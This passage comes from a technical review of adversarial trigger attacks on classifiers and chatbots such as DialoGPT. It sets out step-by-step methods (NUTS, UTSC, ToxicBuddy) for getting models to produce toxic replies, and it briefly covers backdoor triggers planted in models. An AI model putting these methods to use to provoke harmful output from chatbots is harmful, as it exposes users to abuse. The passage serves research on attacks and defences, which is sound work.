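Another way around the obstacle is to search among texts that are already more or less fluent. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called NUTS (natural universal trigger search). It uses a text generator, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers into a phrase. A small change to the numbers changes the phrase as a whole, so the attacker doesn't have to swap words one by one.

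1. The attacker draws a random list of numbers, and the generator turns it into a trigger of three, five or eight words.
2. The attacker puts the trigger in front of a batch of texts and computes how the classifier's loss would change with each number. The choice of a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so Song and colleagues used a sampling trick that lets the gradient pass through it.
3. The attacker moves the numbers in the direction that makes the classifier's errors worse. If they stray more than a fixed distance from the starting point, the attacker pulls them back to that distance.
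4. After 1,000 such steps, the attacker keeps the trigger and starts again from new random numbers, 256 times in all.
5. The attacker ranks the 256 triggers by $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is the classifier's remaining accuracy and $m_2$ is GPT-2's average loss per token on the trigger (the logarithm of its perplexity). The lowest sum wins.

The limit in step 3 controls fluency. If it is too tight, the search can't find strong triggers, and if it is too loose, the numbers can reach values from which the generator produces poor text. Song and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 50 and chose 10 by looking at the results. With the weight in step 5, dividing a trigger's perplexity by 2.7 counts as much as lowering the classifier's accuracy by five percentage points.

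The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, tested with triggers from NUTS and from the method of Wallace and colleagues. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Trigger length | Positive reviews, NUTS | Positive reviews, original search | Negative reviews, NUTS | Negative reviews, original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.0% | 89.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
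| 3 words | 43.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 words | 25.9% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| 8 words | 27.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Fluent triggers are somewhat weaker in every row. The gap in percentage points is largest for three-word triggers on positive reviews, perhaps because there are few natural three-word phrases to choose from. On a second task, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was small or absent at eight words. For pairs of contradictory sentences, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 26.8% with NUTS and to 23.0% with the original search.

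The NUTS triggers are closer to English, but some are still not proper English. One eight-word trigger is "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", and a five-word one is "a flat explosion empty over". The original search gave "drown soggy mixes soggy timeout" for the same task. Song and colleagues restricted both methods to whole words that don't express an opinion, so the baseline trigger makes no sense even though it contains no word fragments.

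The NUTS paper scored the naturalness of its triggers with three automatic measures. Rare words can make a trigger easy to notice. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes", a trigger that Wallace and colleagues found, occur 14 times on average in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. The NUTS triggers were much closer to ordinary text in word frequency and GPT-2 loss. On the sentence-pair task, their GPT-2 loss was even lower than that of the original sentences.

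The third measure, grammar checkers, gives only weak evidence. On the film-review triggers, one online checker found an error rate of 12.5% per word for NUTS and 15.6% for the baseline, and a second found 21.9% and 28.1%. These triggers total only 32 words (three, five and eight words for each of two labels), so the percentages match four errors against five for the first checker and seven against nine for the second. Differences of one or two errors show very little. The second checker found a larger gap on the sentence-pair triggers, 8.3% against 20.8%, which fits four errors against ten in 48 words.

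Including GPT-2's loss in the step 5 ranking made the triggers much more fluent and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. The eight-word triggers for positive reviews lowered accuracy to 26.95% with the loss in the ranking and 26.84% without it, and those for negative reviews lowered it to 8.55% and 7.68%. Including the loss reduced it from 8.80 to 6.85 for the positive-review triggers and from 8.88 to 6.65 for the negative-review triggers, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from around 7,000 to between 770 and 940. Those perplexities are better than UAT-LM's average and worse than UTSC-1's, though the texts differ too much for a close comparison.

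Song and colleagues concluded that there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and attack success. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between remaining accuracy and GPT-2 loss was close to zero (−0.08). The conclusion holds within the generator's output, where an attacker can pick a trigger that is both strong and fairly fluent. But the whole set is weaker than the gibberish from the unrestricted search, so there is still a trade-off between the two methods.

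Choosing among candidates helps only if some of them are readable. Song and colleagues also gave the original search 256 random starts and ranked its triggers by the same formula, but the triggers' strength and naturalness stayed the same. Wallace and colleagues had noticed that different starts ended with about the same loss, which means there are many effective triggers. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) also shows many effective triggers for Mamba, a newer language model with a different architecture from GPT-2. It lists ten of the best six-token triggers from a search, which all score between 0.9956 and 0.9969 but have hardly any tokens in common. The best one decodes to the unreadable "Abdulprehensiveilarverages Gilverages".

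### Penalties with an adjustable weight

Other researchers kept the idea of a fluency term and gave it a weight. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, attacked classifiers by editing existing texts, and minimised

$$\text{attack loss} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \times \text{language-model loss} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \times \text{distance in meaning from the original}.$$

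The attack keeps a probability for every vocabulary token at each position, rather than searching for a single text, and gradient descent adjusts all positions at once. It then draws texts from these probabilities until one fools the classifier. This at least partly avoids the problem of swapping one token at a time. It also corrects the gradient, because the language-model loss now directly includes each candidate token's probability given the preceding tokens.

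The attack loss drops to zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. After that, the total loss can only be lowered by making the text more fluent or closer to the original. UAT-LM has no such cutoff, so its search will always give up some fluency if doing so makes the toxic texts sufficiently more probable. A search for toxicity triggers could use a similar cutoff, since an attacker needs one toxic reply and gains nothing from making it ever more probable.

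The attack by Guo and colleagues cut the accuracy of a news classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. They also printed altered news items produced with and without the fluency term to show its effect. In an item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the version with the term replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union", which is odd but made of real words. The version without it contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". These examples show what kind of damage the term prevents, but not how often it does so.

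The method has an advantage over a search for a toxicity trigger because it starts from a text written by a journalist. Most words stay as they are, and each new word fits into a sensible context. UAT-LM starts from a repeated filler token and has to build both the phrase and its context. However, the method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, which Guo and colleagues thought might make the results less natural.

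They also noticed a problem for any search over tokens. When the search's output is passed to a classifier as text, the classifier may split it into different tokens from the ones the search tested. Their program once produced "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but a classifier that receives "juicy" as text splits it into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and barely weakened the attack. The risk is probably greater for triggers full of word fragments, which an attacker has to type into a chat window as ordinary characters.

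In a paper posted in May 2026, Arockiaraj and colleagues returned to the search of Wallace and colleagues and the film-review task, using three-word triggers. They added a filter that keeps only words that complete a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. Their objective is the classifier's loss minus 0.00005 times the trigger's perplexity. A beam search keeps the five best partial triggers at each step, because always taking the single best word tends to produce jargon.

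The small weight puts the two quantities on similar scales, since the classifier's loss ranged from 0 to 5 and the perplexity from 0 to 100,000. But it also means the penalty hardly matters below a perplexity of a few thousand. A trigger with a perplexity of 100,000 loses 5 points, one with 10,000 loses 0.5, and one with 1,000 loses 0.05. The penalty therefore removes the worst gibberish, and the filter has to separate clumsy phrases from good ones. UAT-LM uses the logarithm of perplexity, so it rewards a drop from 1,000 to 100 as much as one from 100,000 to 10,000.

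The triggers are grammatical, for instance "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". They cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to as low as 4% on positive reviews, and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. The original search reached about 9% on both, so the restrictions seem to have weakened the attack little. However, the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude words that express an opinion. A positive review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" contains a negative judgement, and even "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 38%. The researchers report accuracy and sample triggers but no fluency scores for the finished triggers.

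NUTS and the methods of Guo and Arockiaraj all attack classifiers, not chatbots. A trigger for a classifier has to change a single label, and it usually sits beside a longer human-written text. A toxicity trigger has to change the probabilities of a whole reply, and in a chat it may be the user's entire message. The ranking in NUTS and the stopping point in the attack loss should carry over to chatbots fairly easily, but the figures for how much fluency weakens a trigger may not.

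### Phrases from a language model

Some searches from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to write the candidate phrases. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) deals with backdoors, which are hidden reactions that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a chosen phrase. The target model itself generates candidate phrases for a given position in the text, and a perplexity threshold removes the unnatural ones. The attacker then ranks the rest using an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that balances attack success against stealth. Planting a backdoor is easier than finding a toxicity trigger, because the attacker can choose a natural phrase and train the model to respond to it. The threshold would work equally well in a trigger search, though, and it is stricter than UAT-LM's term, which lets a strong attack make up for any amount of gibberish.

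*Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) comes closer to the original problem, since it looks for universal triggers in models that the attacker doesn't alter. A separate model reads an instruction and writes a short phrase to insert into it. The attacker scores the phrase by its effect on the target model and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring phrases more likely in the next round. Finally, the attacker takes one phrase per instruction and keeps the highest-scoring phrase overall. The phrases should be fluent because they come from a language model that is told to keep them short, although reinforcement learning can push the model towards strange text if strange text scores well. The attacker also scores each phrase only on the instruction that prompted it, so the chosen phrase may not work on other instructions.

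Jones and colleagues had already described this trade-off when they compared ARCA with earlier work by Perez and colleagues, who trained a language model to write prompts that lead to toxic replies. They argued that a language model makes the prompts more natural, but that ARCA needs far less computation and can find rarer behaviour.

The remaining option is to avoid the problem by using a single-word trigger. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) did this in an attack on a fact-checking model, because longer triggers would need extra objectives to produce well-formed claims. The most effective words were often negations such as "not", "neither" and "nowhere", which are ordinary words but tend to reverse the claim they are added to. Whether a single-word trigger reads naturally depends entirely on the text around it.

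## Fit with the conversation: an utterance written around one trigger word

A trigger can be good English and still make no sense where it appears. If a chatbot has just written that it grew tomatoes on its balcony, "Why do some people always complain" is fluent but doesn't respond to that message, and a moderator reading the log might wonder where it came from. UAT-LM can't prevent this because its objective doesn't include the conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues warned that such triggers will generally break the flow of the conversation, even if they make sense by themselves.

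One remedy would be to condition the fluency term on the conversation so far, $h$, making it $\sum_{j} \log P(a_j \mid h, a_{<j})$. The search would then favour triggers that are likely as the next turn. But the attacker would have to run a new search for every conversation, and the search could still get stuck between fluent phrases. Mehrabi and colleagues instead searched for a single trigger word and let DialoGPT write the rest of the utterance. They called the attack UTSC, short for "unigram trigger with selection criteria", where a unigram is a single token.

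### How the attack builds an utterance

The adversary proceeds in four steps.

1. It runs the original trigger search with a trigger length of one, several times, from different starting tokens such as "the" and "a". Each run returns a trigger word.
2. For each trigger word, it gives DialoGPT the conversation so far followed by that word, and DialoGPT writes an utterance.
3. It scores the toxicity of each utterance, normally by averaging the scores of three classifiers.
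4. It picks one utterance by its score and sends it. UTSC-1 sends the most toxic candidate, UTSC-2 the least toxic one above the toxicity threshold, and UTSC-3 the least toxic of all.

Mehrabi and colleagues generated ten candidates per attack. An adversary that already has its trigger words therefore needs to generate only ten short utterances and compute thirty classifier scores for each attack, which is far less work than a new search.

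The first step relies on the search being inexact. An exact search over single tokens would return the same best word every time. The actual search evaluates only a shortlist of tokens chosen using the gradient. The shortlist depends on the starting token, so different starting tokens can lead to different words.

In the second step, DialoGPT treats a dialogue as one long text, so adding a word after the history has the same effect as fixing the first word of the next turn. If the history is $h$ and the trigger word is $w$, DialoGPT picks each further token $u_k$ of the utterance using the probabilities

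$$p(u_k \mid h, w, u_2, \dots, u_{k-1}), \qquad k = 2, 3, \dots$$

The table shows what this might produce in the conversation about tomatoes, with four candidates instead of ten. The words, utterances and scores are invented.

| Trigger word | Utterance written around it | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| hate | hate tomatoes, they taste like wet cardboard | 0.42 |
| stupid | stupid squirrels ate all of mine | 0.58 |
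| nobody | nobody cares about your balcony | 0.47 |
| complain | complain all you want, mine died in june | 0.12 |

All four respond to the message about tomatoes. UTSC-1 would send the remark about squirrels, and UTSC-3 would send the one about the plants that died in June.

The real attacks could be much rougher. In an example from Mehrabi and colleagues, the conversation starts with a sentence about adoring cats, and the defender has just written "What a cute kitty cat". UTSC-1 sent "racist cat" and UTSC-3 sent "letter of disapproval". The first keeps to the subject, though it is hard to imagine a person writing it. The second is a well-formed phrase that has nothing to do with cats. The defender replied "I hate cats" both times, which is mild for a successful toxicity attack.

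So giving the history to the dialogue model makes a fitting utterance more likely but doesn't guarantee one. DialoGPT-small writes poorly by later standards, and in this example it had only the topic sentence and one utterance from each side as context. Human raters still found the attacks from UTSC-1 more relevant to the conversation than those from UAT and UAT-LM.

### Where the fluency comes from

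UAT-LM searches for a whole sequence of tokens that elicits toxic output, while UTSC searches only for a trigger word. DialoGPT then writes the rest of the utterance as a likely continuation of that word, without optimizing it for the attack. The later words can also make sense of the trigger, as when "stupid" turns out to describe squirrels.

The effect of one odd word on the perplexity depends on the length of the utterance. Suppose the trigger word has a probability of one in a million and the other words have the perplexity of ordinary DialoGPT text, about 39. An utterance of $L$ tokens then has a perplexity of

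$$\left(10^6\right)^{1/L} \times 39^{(L-1)/L}.$$

This gives about 6,200 for two tokens, 300 for five and 110 for ten. Mehrabi and colleagues measured an average of about 160 for UTSC-1, which would fit utterances of around seven tokens. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a single forced word hurts fluency much less in a sentence of normal length than in a phrase like "racist cat".

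Mehrabi and colleagues also tried choosing among the candidates by utterance length and found no significant signal. They mentioned perplexity as another possible criterion but did not test it. An adversary that scored each candidate on how well it continued the conversation could probably have rejected "letter of disapproval", but it might also have rejected its more effective attacks.

### What the attack gives up

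The original triggers are universal, so anyone can reuse a published one on any input without access to the model's internals. Wallace and colleagues also noted that universal attacks often transfer to other models.

UTSC searches for trigger words without using the conversation, so the same words can be reused everywhere. But the adversary has to write a new utterance each time, which requires the conversation so far and a running dialogue model. Mehrabi and colleagues used a copy of the defender to write the utterances. A different chatbot could presumably write utterances that fit the conversation just as well or better, but they did not test whether the attack would still succeed.

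Universal triggers are also useful for studying a model. Wallace and colleagues tested a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the classifier labelled as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence had followed from the first. Since the same word works on almost every such pair, it points to a general fault in the classifier. Song and colleagues likewise argued that universal attacks reveal more serious shortcomings than attacks on single inputs. A successful UTSC attack only shows that one utterance drew a toxic reply in one conversation, so it takes many such attacks to learn anything general about the chatbot.

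Phrases like "Why would you say that?" and "I don't agree" are sensible responses to nearly any message. A search limited to phrases like these might find a universal trigger that also fits the conversation, but it would have few options and the attack might be weak.

Searching for only one token also limits the strength of the attack. The search looks for a word after which the model is likely to write toxic text. When the adversary starts its turn with that word, the text that follows is the rest of the adversary's own utterance. The word therefore pushes the adversary's message towards toxicity first, and affects the defender's reply only after several more words. The search includes neither those words nor the conversation before them.

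The adversary doesn't check the defender's likely reply when selecting an utterance either. It has a copy of the defender, so it could generate a reply to each of the ten candidates and send the one that got the most toxic reply. Mehrabi and colleagues had it score only its own utterances, because Xu and colleagues had found that toxic messages tend to draw toxic replies.

In *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a program to attack DialoGPT by editing a user's existing turn. Given the conversation before that turn, the program replaces, deletes or inserts tokens over several passes. It learns from a classifier's judgment of whether DialoGPT's reply is malevolent, meaning offensive or objectionable. The edited turn should be fluent, stay close in meaning to the original, and be no more malevolent than the original.

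In Ren and colleagues' example, the user has just been insulted and asks why people deserve that for having an opinion. The edited version is "Why do I always have stupid opinions?", and DialoGPT's answer changes from calling the user unfunny to calling the user stupid. The edited question is fluent and suits the quarrel, but the user now accepts the insult instead of objecting to it, which changes the meaning. Ren and colleagues measure closeness in meaning by comparing the embeddings of the two texts, and the edit seems to have passed this check.

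Ren and colleagues criticised an earlier attack, ToxicBuddy, because it ignores the conversation when writing its messages. The messages are mostly about politics, which makes them easy to detect in a chat about anything else. They also noticed that attack programs tend to turn many different messages into the same text, which works but is conspicuous, so they counted repeated attacks only once. By this count, their method's success rate was 126.9% higher than that of the best competing method on one dataset and 56.5% higher on the other. However, their method is even less universal than UTSC, since it needs a user's turn to edit and a chatbot to train against.

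### The same idea in fact-checking

*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) combined one-word triggers with a language model two years before UTSC. The target was a fact checker, a program that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein first put each trigger word in front of existing claims. On average over the ten best triggers for each kind of error, this lowered the fact checker's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, from 0.866 to 0.602.

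Eight of the top 18 triggers were negations, which can reverse a claim, so the fact checker was not always wrong to change its verdict. Atanasova and colleagues added a second term to the search to reward words that keep the claim's meaning close to the original, as measured by a separate model. This left only one negation among the top 18 triggers but raised the fact checker's F1 score back to 0.763, so part of the attack's apparent strength had come from changing what the claims said.

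The claims were still nonsensical, since the trigger was just an extra word at the front. Their average perplexity rose only from 11.92 to 12.96, so it is evidently a poor way to detect one misplaced word.

To get proper sentences, Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a claim from a piece of evidence and a list of five words. During training, one word came from the real claim and four were random, so that GPT-2 would learn to use the word that fitted and ignore the rest. For the attack, they supplied five trigger words. They kept the claims that contained at least one trigger and that a separate inference model classified as having the intended relationship to the evidence.

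GPT-2 wrote "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" when given evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean and a list of trigger words that included "major" and "friends". The claim is natural and true, and the fact checker misclassified it. But "major" was already in the evidence, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to the trigger. Given evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region and a list that included "against", GPT-2 wrote "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", which is grammatical but meaningless.

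The 312 generated claims had an average quality rating of 4.48, which Atanasova and colleagues took as a sign that most were highly coherent. The fact checker scored 0.635 on claims written with meaning-preserving triggers and 0.534 on those written with other triggers. The filter for the intended relationship worked less well, with an F1 score of only 58.9 out of 100 when people checked whether the claims had the intended label.

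The evidence in this attack plays the same role as the conversation history in UTSC. GPT-2 can select from five triggers before it generates the sentence and place one anywhere in it, whereas DialoGPT has to begin with the trigger it is given. UTSC compensates by generating ten utterances and then selecting among them. It also doesn't need a specially trained generator, because a dialogue model already produces replies to conversations.

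### Whether the trigger word does the work

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on their triggers by hiding the trigger from the defender and having it reply again. They meant this only as a comparison for their own defence, since a real defender wouldn't know which word was the trigger. The table gives the percentage drop in the number of toxic replies.

| Attack | Hidden from the defender | Fall in toxic replies |
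|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | The trigger word | 75% |
| UTSC-2 | The trigger word | 50% |
| UTSC-3 | The trigger word | 0% |
| UAT | All six trigger tokens | 71% |
| UAT | One trigger token | 71% |
| UAT-LM | All six trigger tokens | 77% |
| UAT-LM | One trigger token | 55% |

For triggers from the original search, hiding one token had as much effect as hiding all six. This agrees with the ordering test by Subhash and colleagues, in which most rearrangements of a trigger stopped it from working. UAT-LM triggers were less affected by hiding one token, perhaps because they contain more than one toxic word.

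With UTSC-1, a quarter of the toxic replies were still toxic when the trigger word was hidden. Mehrabi and colleagues explained that the words DialoGPT writes after the trigger can be more toxic than the trigger and matter more to the defender's reply. With UTSC-3, hiding the trigger prevented none of the toxic replies. That makes sense if UTSC-3, by choosing the least toxic of the ten utterances, tends to choose those in which the trigger had little influence. For instance, if an utterance begins with "letter of disapproval", the trigger would be "letter", and DialoGPT would have added the only negative word, "disapproval".

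Their own defence also hides words from the defender, but it chooses them by tracing back from the toxic word in the reply to the word in the attack that made it likely. Hiding one word chosen this way stopped every toxic reply to the three UTSC attacks, as measured by Toxic-bert. Often, the dialogue model had written the hidden word.

Hiding any word changes the input, though, so the defender writes a new reply. Most replies are harmless even under attack, so some of the new ones would probably be harmless whichever word was hidden. Mehrabi and colleagues did not hide random words for comparison, so the 75% may overstate the importance of the trigger in UTSC-1. The same effect would have raised the figure for UTSC-3, which makes its 0% even more surprising.

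It could also be chance, because Mehrabi and colleagues give percentages without counts and the samples may be small. The 75% could be three replies out of four, and the 50% one out of two. The two UAT-LM figures, 77% and 55%, should come from the same conversations. Getting both takes at least 22 toxic replies with ordinary rounding, or nine if the decimals were cut off. UTSC-3 was the weakest attack and probably produced fewer toxic replies than UAT-LM. If it produced three, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true figure as high as 63%, and if it produced ten, as high as 26%.

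A more direct test would leave out the trigger search. DialoGPT could write ten utterances from the conversation alone, and the adversary could send the most toxic one. The comparison without an attack doesn't test this, because it uses ordinary DialoGPT conversations in which nobody picks the most toxic of several utterances. If picking from ten ordinary utterances worked about as well as UTSC-1, the trigger words would add little beyond the selection rule.

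## Harmless wording: must the attack itself be toxic?

An attack can be fluent and fit the conversation but still be an obvious insult. In UTSC, the adversary generates ten candidate utterances and selects one by its toxicity score. Mehrabi and colleagues tried three selection rules, ranging from picking the most toxic candidate to picking the least toxic, so their results show how much less effective an attack is when its wording is harmless.

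### Three rules for choosing an utterance

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the toxicity scores of the candidates, with $n = 10$, and let $T$ be the threshold above which an utterance counts as toxic. The three rules send the candidates with these numbers:

$$i_{\text{UTSC-1}} = \arg\max_{i} x_i, \qquad i_{\text{UTSC-3}} = \arg\min_{i} x_i,$$

$$i_{\text{UTSC-2}} = \begin{cases} \arg\min_{i}\,\{x_i \mid x_i \ge T\} & \text{if some } x_i \ge T, \\ \arg\max_{i} x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

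If no candidate reaches the threshold, UTSC-2 selects the most toxic one. The table shows the rules applied to two sets of ten invented scores, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Conversation | Scores of the ten candidates | UTSC-1 sends | UTSC-2 sends | UTSC-3 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel about football | 0.06, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.37, 0.45, 0.52, 0.66, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| A chat about baking bread | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.13, 0.16, 0.21, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

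In the chat about bread, no candidate reaches 0.5, so UTSC-2 sends the same utterance as UTSC-1. UTSC-2 doesn't always send a mild utterance. If the candidate with 0.41 had scored 0.90, it would have been the only one above the threshold, and UTSC-2 would have sent it.

### How toxic the attacks and the replies were

Mehrabi and colleagues used Perspective API to score each rule's utterances and the defender's replies in 100 conversations per rule.

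| Rule | Attack, average | Attack, highest | Reply, average | Reply, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| UTSC-2 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

UTSC-2 looks for toxic utterances, but its attacks average below 0.5 on Perspective API for two reasons. First, the adversary chose utterances by the average score of three classifiers, so an utterance could pass the threshold despite a low score from Perspective API. Second, the adversary used a fallback when no candidate passed. In a variant where the adversary used only Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.5, the attacks still averaged 0.50, with a variance of 0.06. If every attack had reached 0.5, nearly all of them would have scored almost exactly 0.5, and the variance would have been close to zero. With that average and variance, at least 12 of the 100 attacks must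 have scored below 0.5, which happens only when no candidate passes.

More toxic attacks drew more toxic replies. Average reply toxicity differs by 0.10 between UTSC-1 and UTSC-3, about four times the standard error of that difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. UTSC-2 lies between them, a little over two standard errors from each.

The table has no row for conversations without an attack, so we can't tell from it whether UTSC-3 made the replies more toxic than usual. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) provides a rough baseline. In that study, a larger version of DialoGPT replied to messages from a dataset that allows no offensive language, and its replies averaged 0.075. The 0.11 for UTSC-3 is slightly higher, but the models, messages and method of generating replies all differ, so the attack may have had little or no effect.

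A harmless message can still come right before a toxic reply. When the adversary picked the least toxic candidate by Perspective API alone, none of its 100 messages scored above 0.14, yet the most toxic reply scored 0.64. Such replies were rare. Given the average and variance for UTSC-3, at most nine of its 100 replies reached 0.5, even allowing for rounding. The same calculation gives at most 17 for UTSC-2 and 40 for UTSC-1.

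### How often the attacks worked

UTSC-1 and UAT-LM had the highest attack success rates according to Toxic-bert and Perspective API, while the gibberish from the original search (UAT) had the highest according to the Safety classifier. UTSC-3 was the weakest attack and UTSC-2 the second weakest. So the toxicity of the attack matters under all three classifiers, but whether a readable attack beats gibberish depends on the classifier.

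Mehrabi and colleagues also paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge the replies to UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1, with three workers for each conversation. The workers considered about 20% of the replies to each attack toxic, close to the figures from Perspective API. They did not rate replies to UTSC-2 or UTSC-3, so the evidence on harmless attacks comes from software alone.

Each rate comes from a single run of 100 conversations, so two attacks with rates near 20% would have to differ by around 12 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance, unless the attacks were compared conversation by conversation. The order of the leading attacks could easily change in a second run.

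Mehrabi and colleagues report that 10% of their handwritten attacks succeeded, but not how many they tried. The person attacking also chose the topic freely and attacked immediately, whereas the program had to attack in the third turn of a conversation on a set topic. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people or programs are better at this. Crowdworkers with more time did much better than 10% in the test by Xu and colleagues.

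The topic of a conversation doesn't have to be heated for an attack to work. Conversations that began with a neutral sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia were at least as vulnerable as those that began with a more sensitive one from Reddit. The choice of classifier for selecting the attack also made little difference. When the adversary used only Toxic-bert, its attacks had an average Perspective score of 0.57 and the replies averaged 0.19, nearly the same as with all three classifiers. This makes it less likely that the adversary was just exploiting the quirks of one classifier.

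### An attack trained on harmless messages

UTSC-3 selects harmless messages without regard to whether they draw toxic replies. Si and colleagues instead collected harmless messages that had already drawn toxic replies and trained a program, ToxicBuddy, to write more of them. They built it in four steps.

1. They sent a large sample of forum posts, each between 5 and 20 words long, to two chatbots: BlenderBot-small, with about 90 million parameters, and TwitterBot, with over 700 million. The posts came from Reddit and from /pol/, a politics board on the forum 4chan that is known for its toxicity.
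2. They scored every post and every reply with Perspective API, and kept the /pol/ posts that scored below 0.5 and drew a reply of 0.5 or more.
3. They continued the training of a small GPT-2 on these posts, so that it would write similar ones.
4. They had it write 3,000 new messages and sent them to chatbots that had played no part in the first three steps.

Each message opened a new conversation, so the attack did not have to fit any earlier turns. The attacker also needs no access to the target's internals, unlike the adversary in Mehrabi and colleagues' work.

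Si and colleagues measured success by the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, the share of all query-reply pairs in which a query scored non-toxic receives a reply scored toxic. The table gives this rate for ToxicBuddy, two improved versions and three existing datasets.

| Messages | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, trained on the most effective groups of posts | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
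| ToxicBuddy, with fixed openings | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Polite conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |
| Messages that crowdworkers wrote to be offensive | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Messages that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a chatbot | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |

For the first improvement, Si and colleagues sorted the successful posts into 100 groups by similarity and trained only on the 25 groups with the most toxic replies. For the second, they made GPT-2 start its messages with three-word openings that were common among the successful posts, such as "why do people". Questions had been especially successful in the first step.

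The 8.27% rate for DialoGPT is based on 3,000 messages, so its margin of error runs from about 7% to 9%, a much narrower range than in Mehrabi and colleagues' study. The attack did far better on TwitterBot, the chatbot that had supplied its training examples, reaching 23.47% and up to 37.67% after the first improvement. But the version trained on BlenderBot-small's failures reached only 2.70% on BlenderBot-small. Si and colleagues suggested that this chatbot reacts strongly to small changes in a message, so imitations of a successful post often fail.

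Some of the successful messages are harmless. "What did The Simpsons mean by this?" had a toxicity score of 0.058, and BlenderBot-small gave an antisemitic answer that scored 0.753. Others are harmless only according to their toxicity scores. ToxicBuddy asked DialoGPT "Why are Americans so blind?" and asked BlenderBot-medium whether white people would survive. Many of the original posts were about race, gender or politics. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) follows Perspective in defining toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A politely worded loaded question can easily fall outside that definition.

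Perspective API also misclassifies some replies. Si and colleagues had three members of their team label 950 messages and replies, then compared the majority label with the API's. The labelers agreed with only about half of the API's toxic labels (precision 0.53). For example, the API flagged a remark that something "just makes you look silly". It also missed about a third of the texts the labelers considered toxic (recall 0.64). Because the API makes both kinds of error, the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

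### Why toxic messages score low on this measure

The non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{rate} = P(\text{query non-toxic}) \times P(\text{reply toxic} \mid \text{query non-toxic}).$$

If every message in a dataset is toxic, the first factor is zero, so the rate is zero even if every reply is abusive. The crowdworkers' offensive messages had an average score of 0.67, so most of them probably could not count toward the rate. Their rate of 0.67% on DialoGPT therefore doesn't show that offensive messages fail to provoke abusive replies.

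Measured by the average toxicity of the replies, however, the two kinds of message were about equally effective. DialoGPT's replies averaged 0.169 after the offensive messages and 0.182 after ToxicBuddy's, while BlenderBot-large's averaged 0.182 after the offensive messages and 0.180 after ToxicBuddy's.

Another column in Si and colleagues' results favours ToxicBuddy. The Safety classifier marked 3.70% of DialoGPT's replies to ToxicBuddy as unsafe, and none of its replies to the offensive messages. Si and colleagues describe this as a share of all replies, which would make it independent of the query's toxicity. But the share never exceeds the non-toxic-to-toxic rate for any dataset or chatbot, which is surprising because Mehrabi and colleagues found this classifier to be the most sensitive of their three. The share may cover only replies already counted in that rate.

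The comparison between ToxicBuddy and UAT-LM has the same weakness. Si and colleagues put UAT-LM triggers in front of the Reddit sentences from Mehrabi and colleagues and reported rates of 2.00% on DialoGPT and 0% on BlenderBot-medium, against 8.27% and 3.27% for ToxicBuddy. The UAT-LM messages were more toxic on average (0.303 against 0.223), so more of them were probably disqualified. Mehrabi and colleagues used 50 Reddit sentences, and if Si and colleagues used the same 50, then 2.00% is a single reply. Si and colleagues did not test UTSC-3, which Mehrabi and colleagues designed to be non-toxic and which would have been a more suitable baseline.

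### Do milder messages work better?

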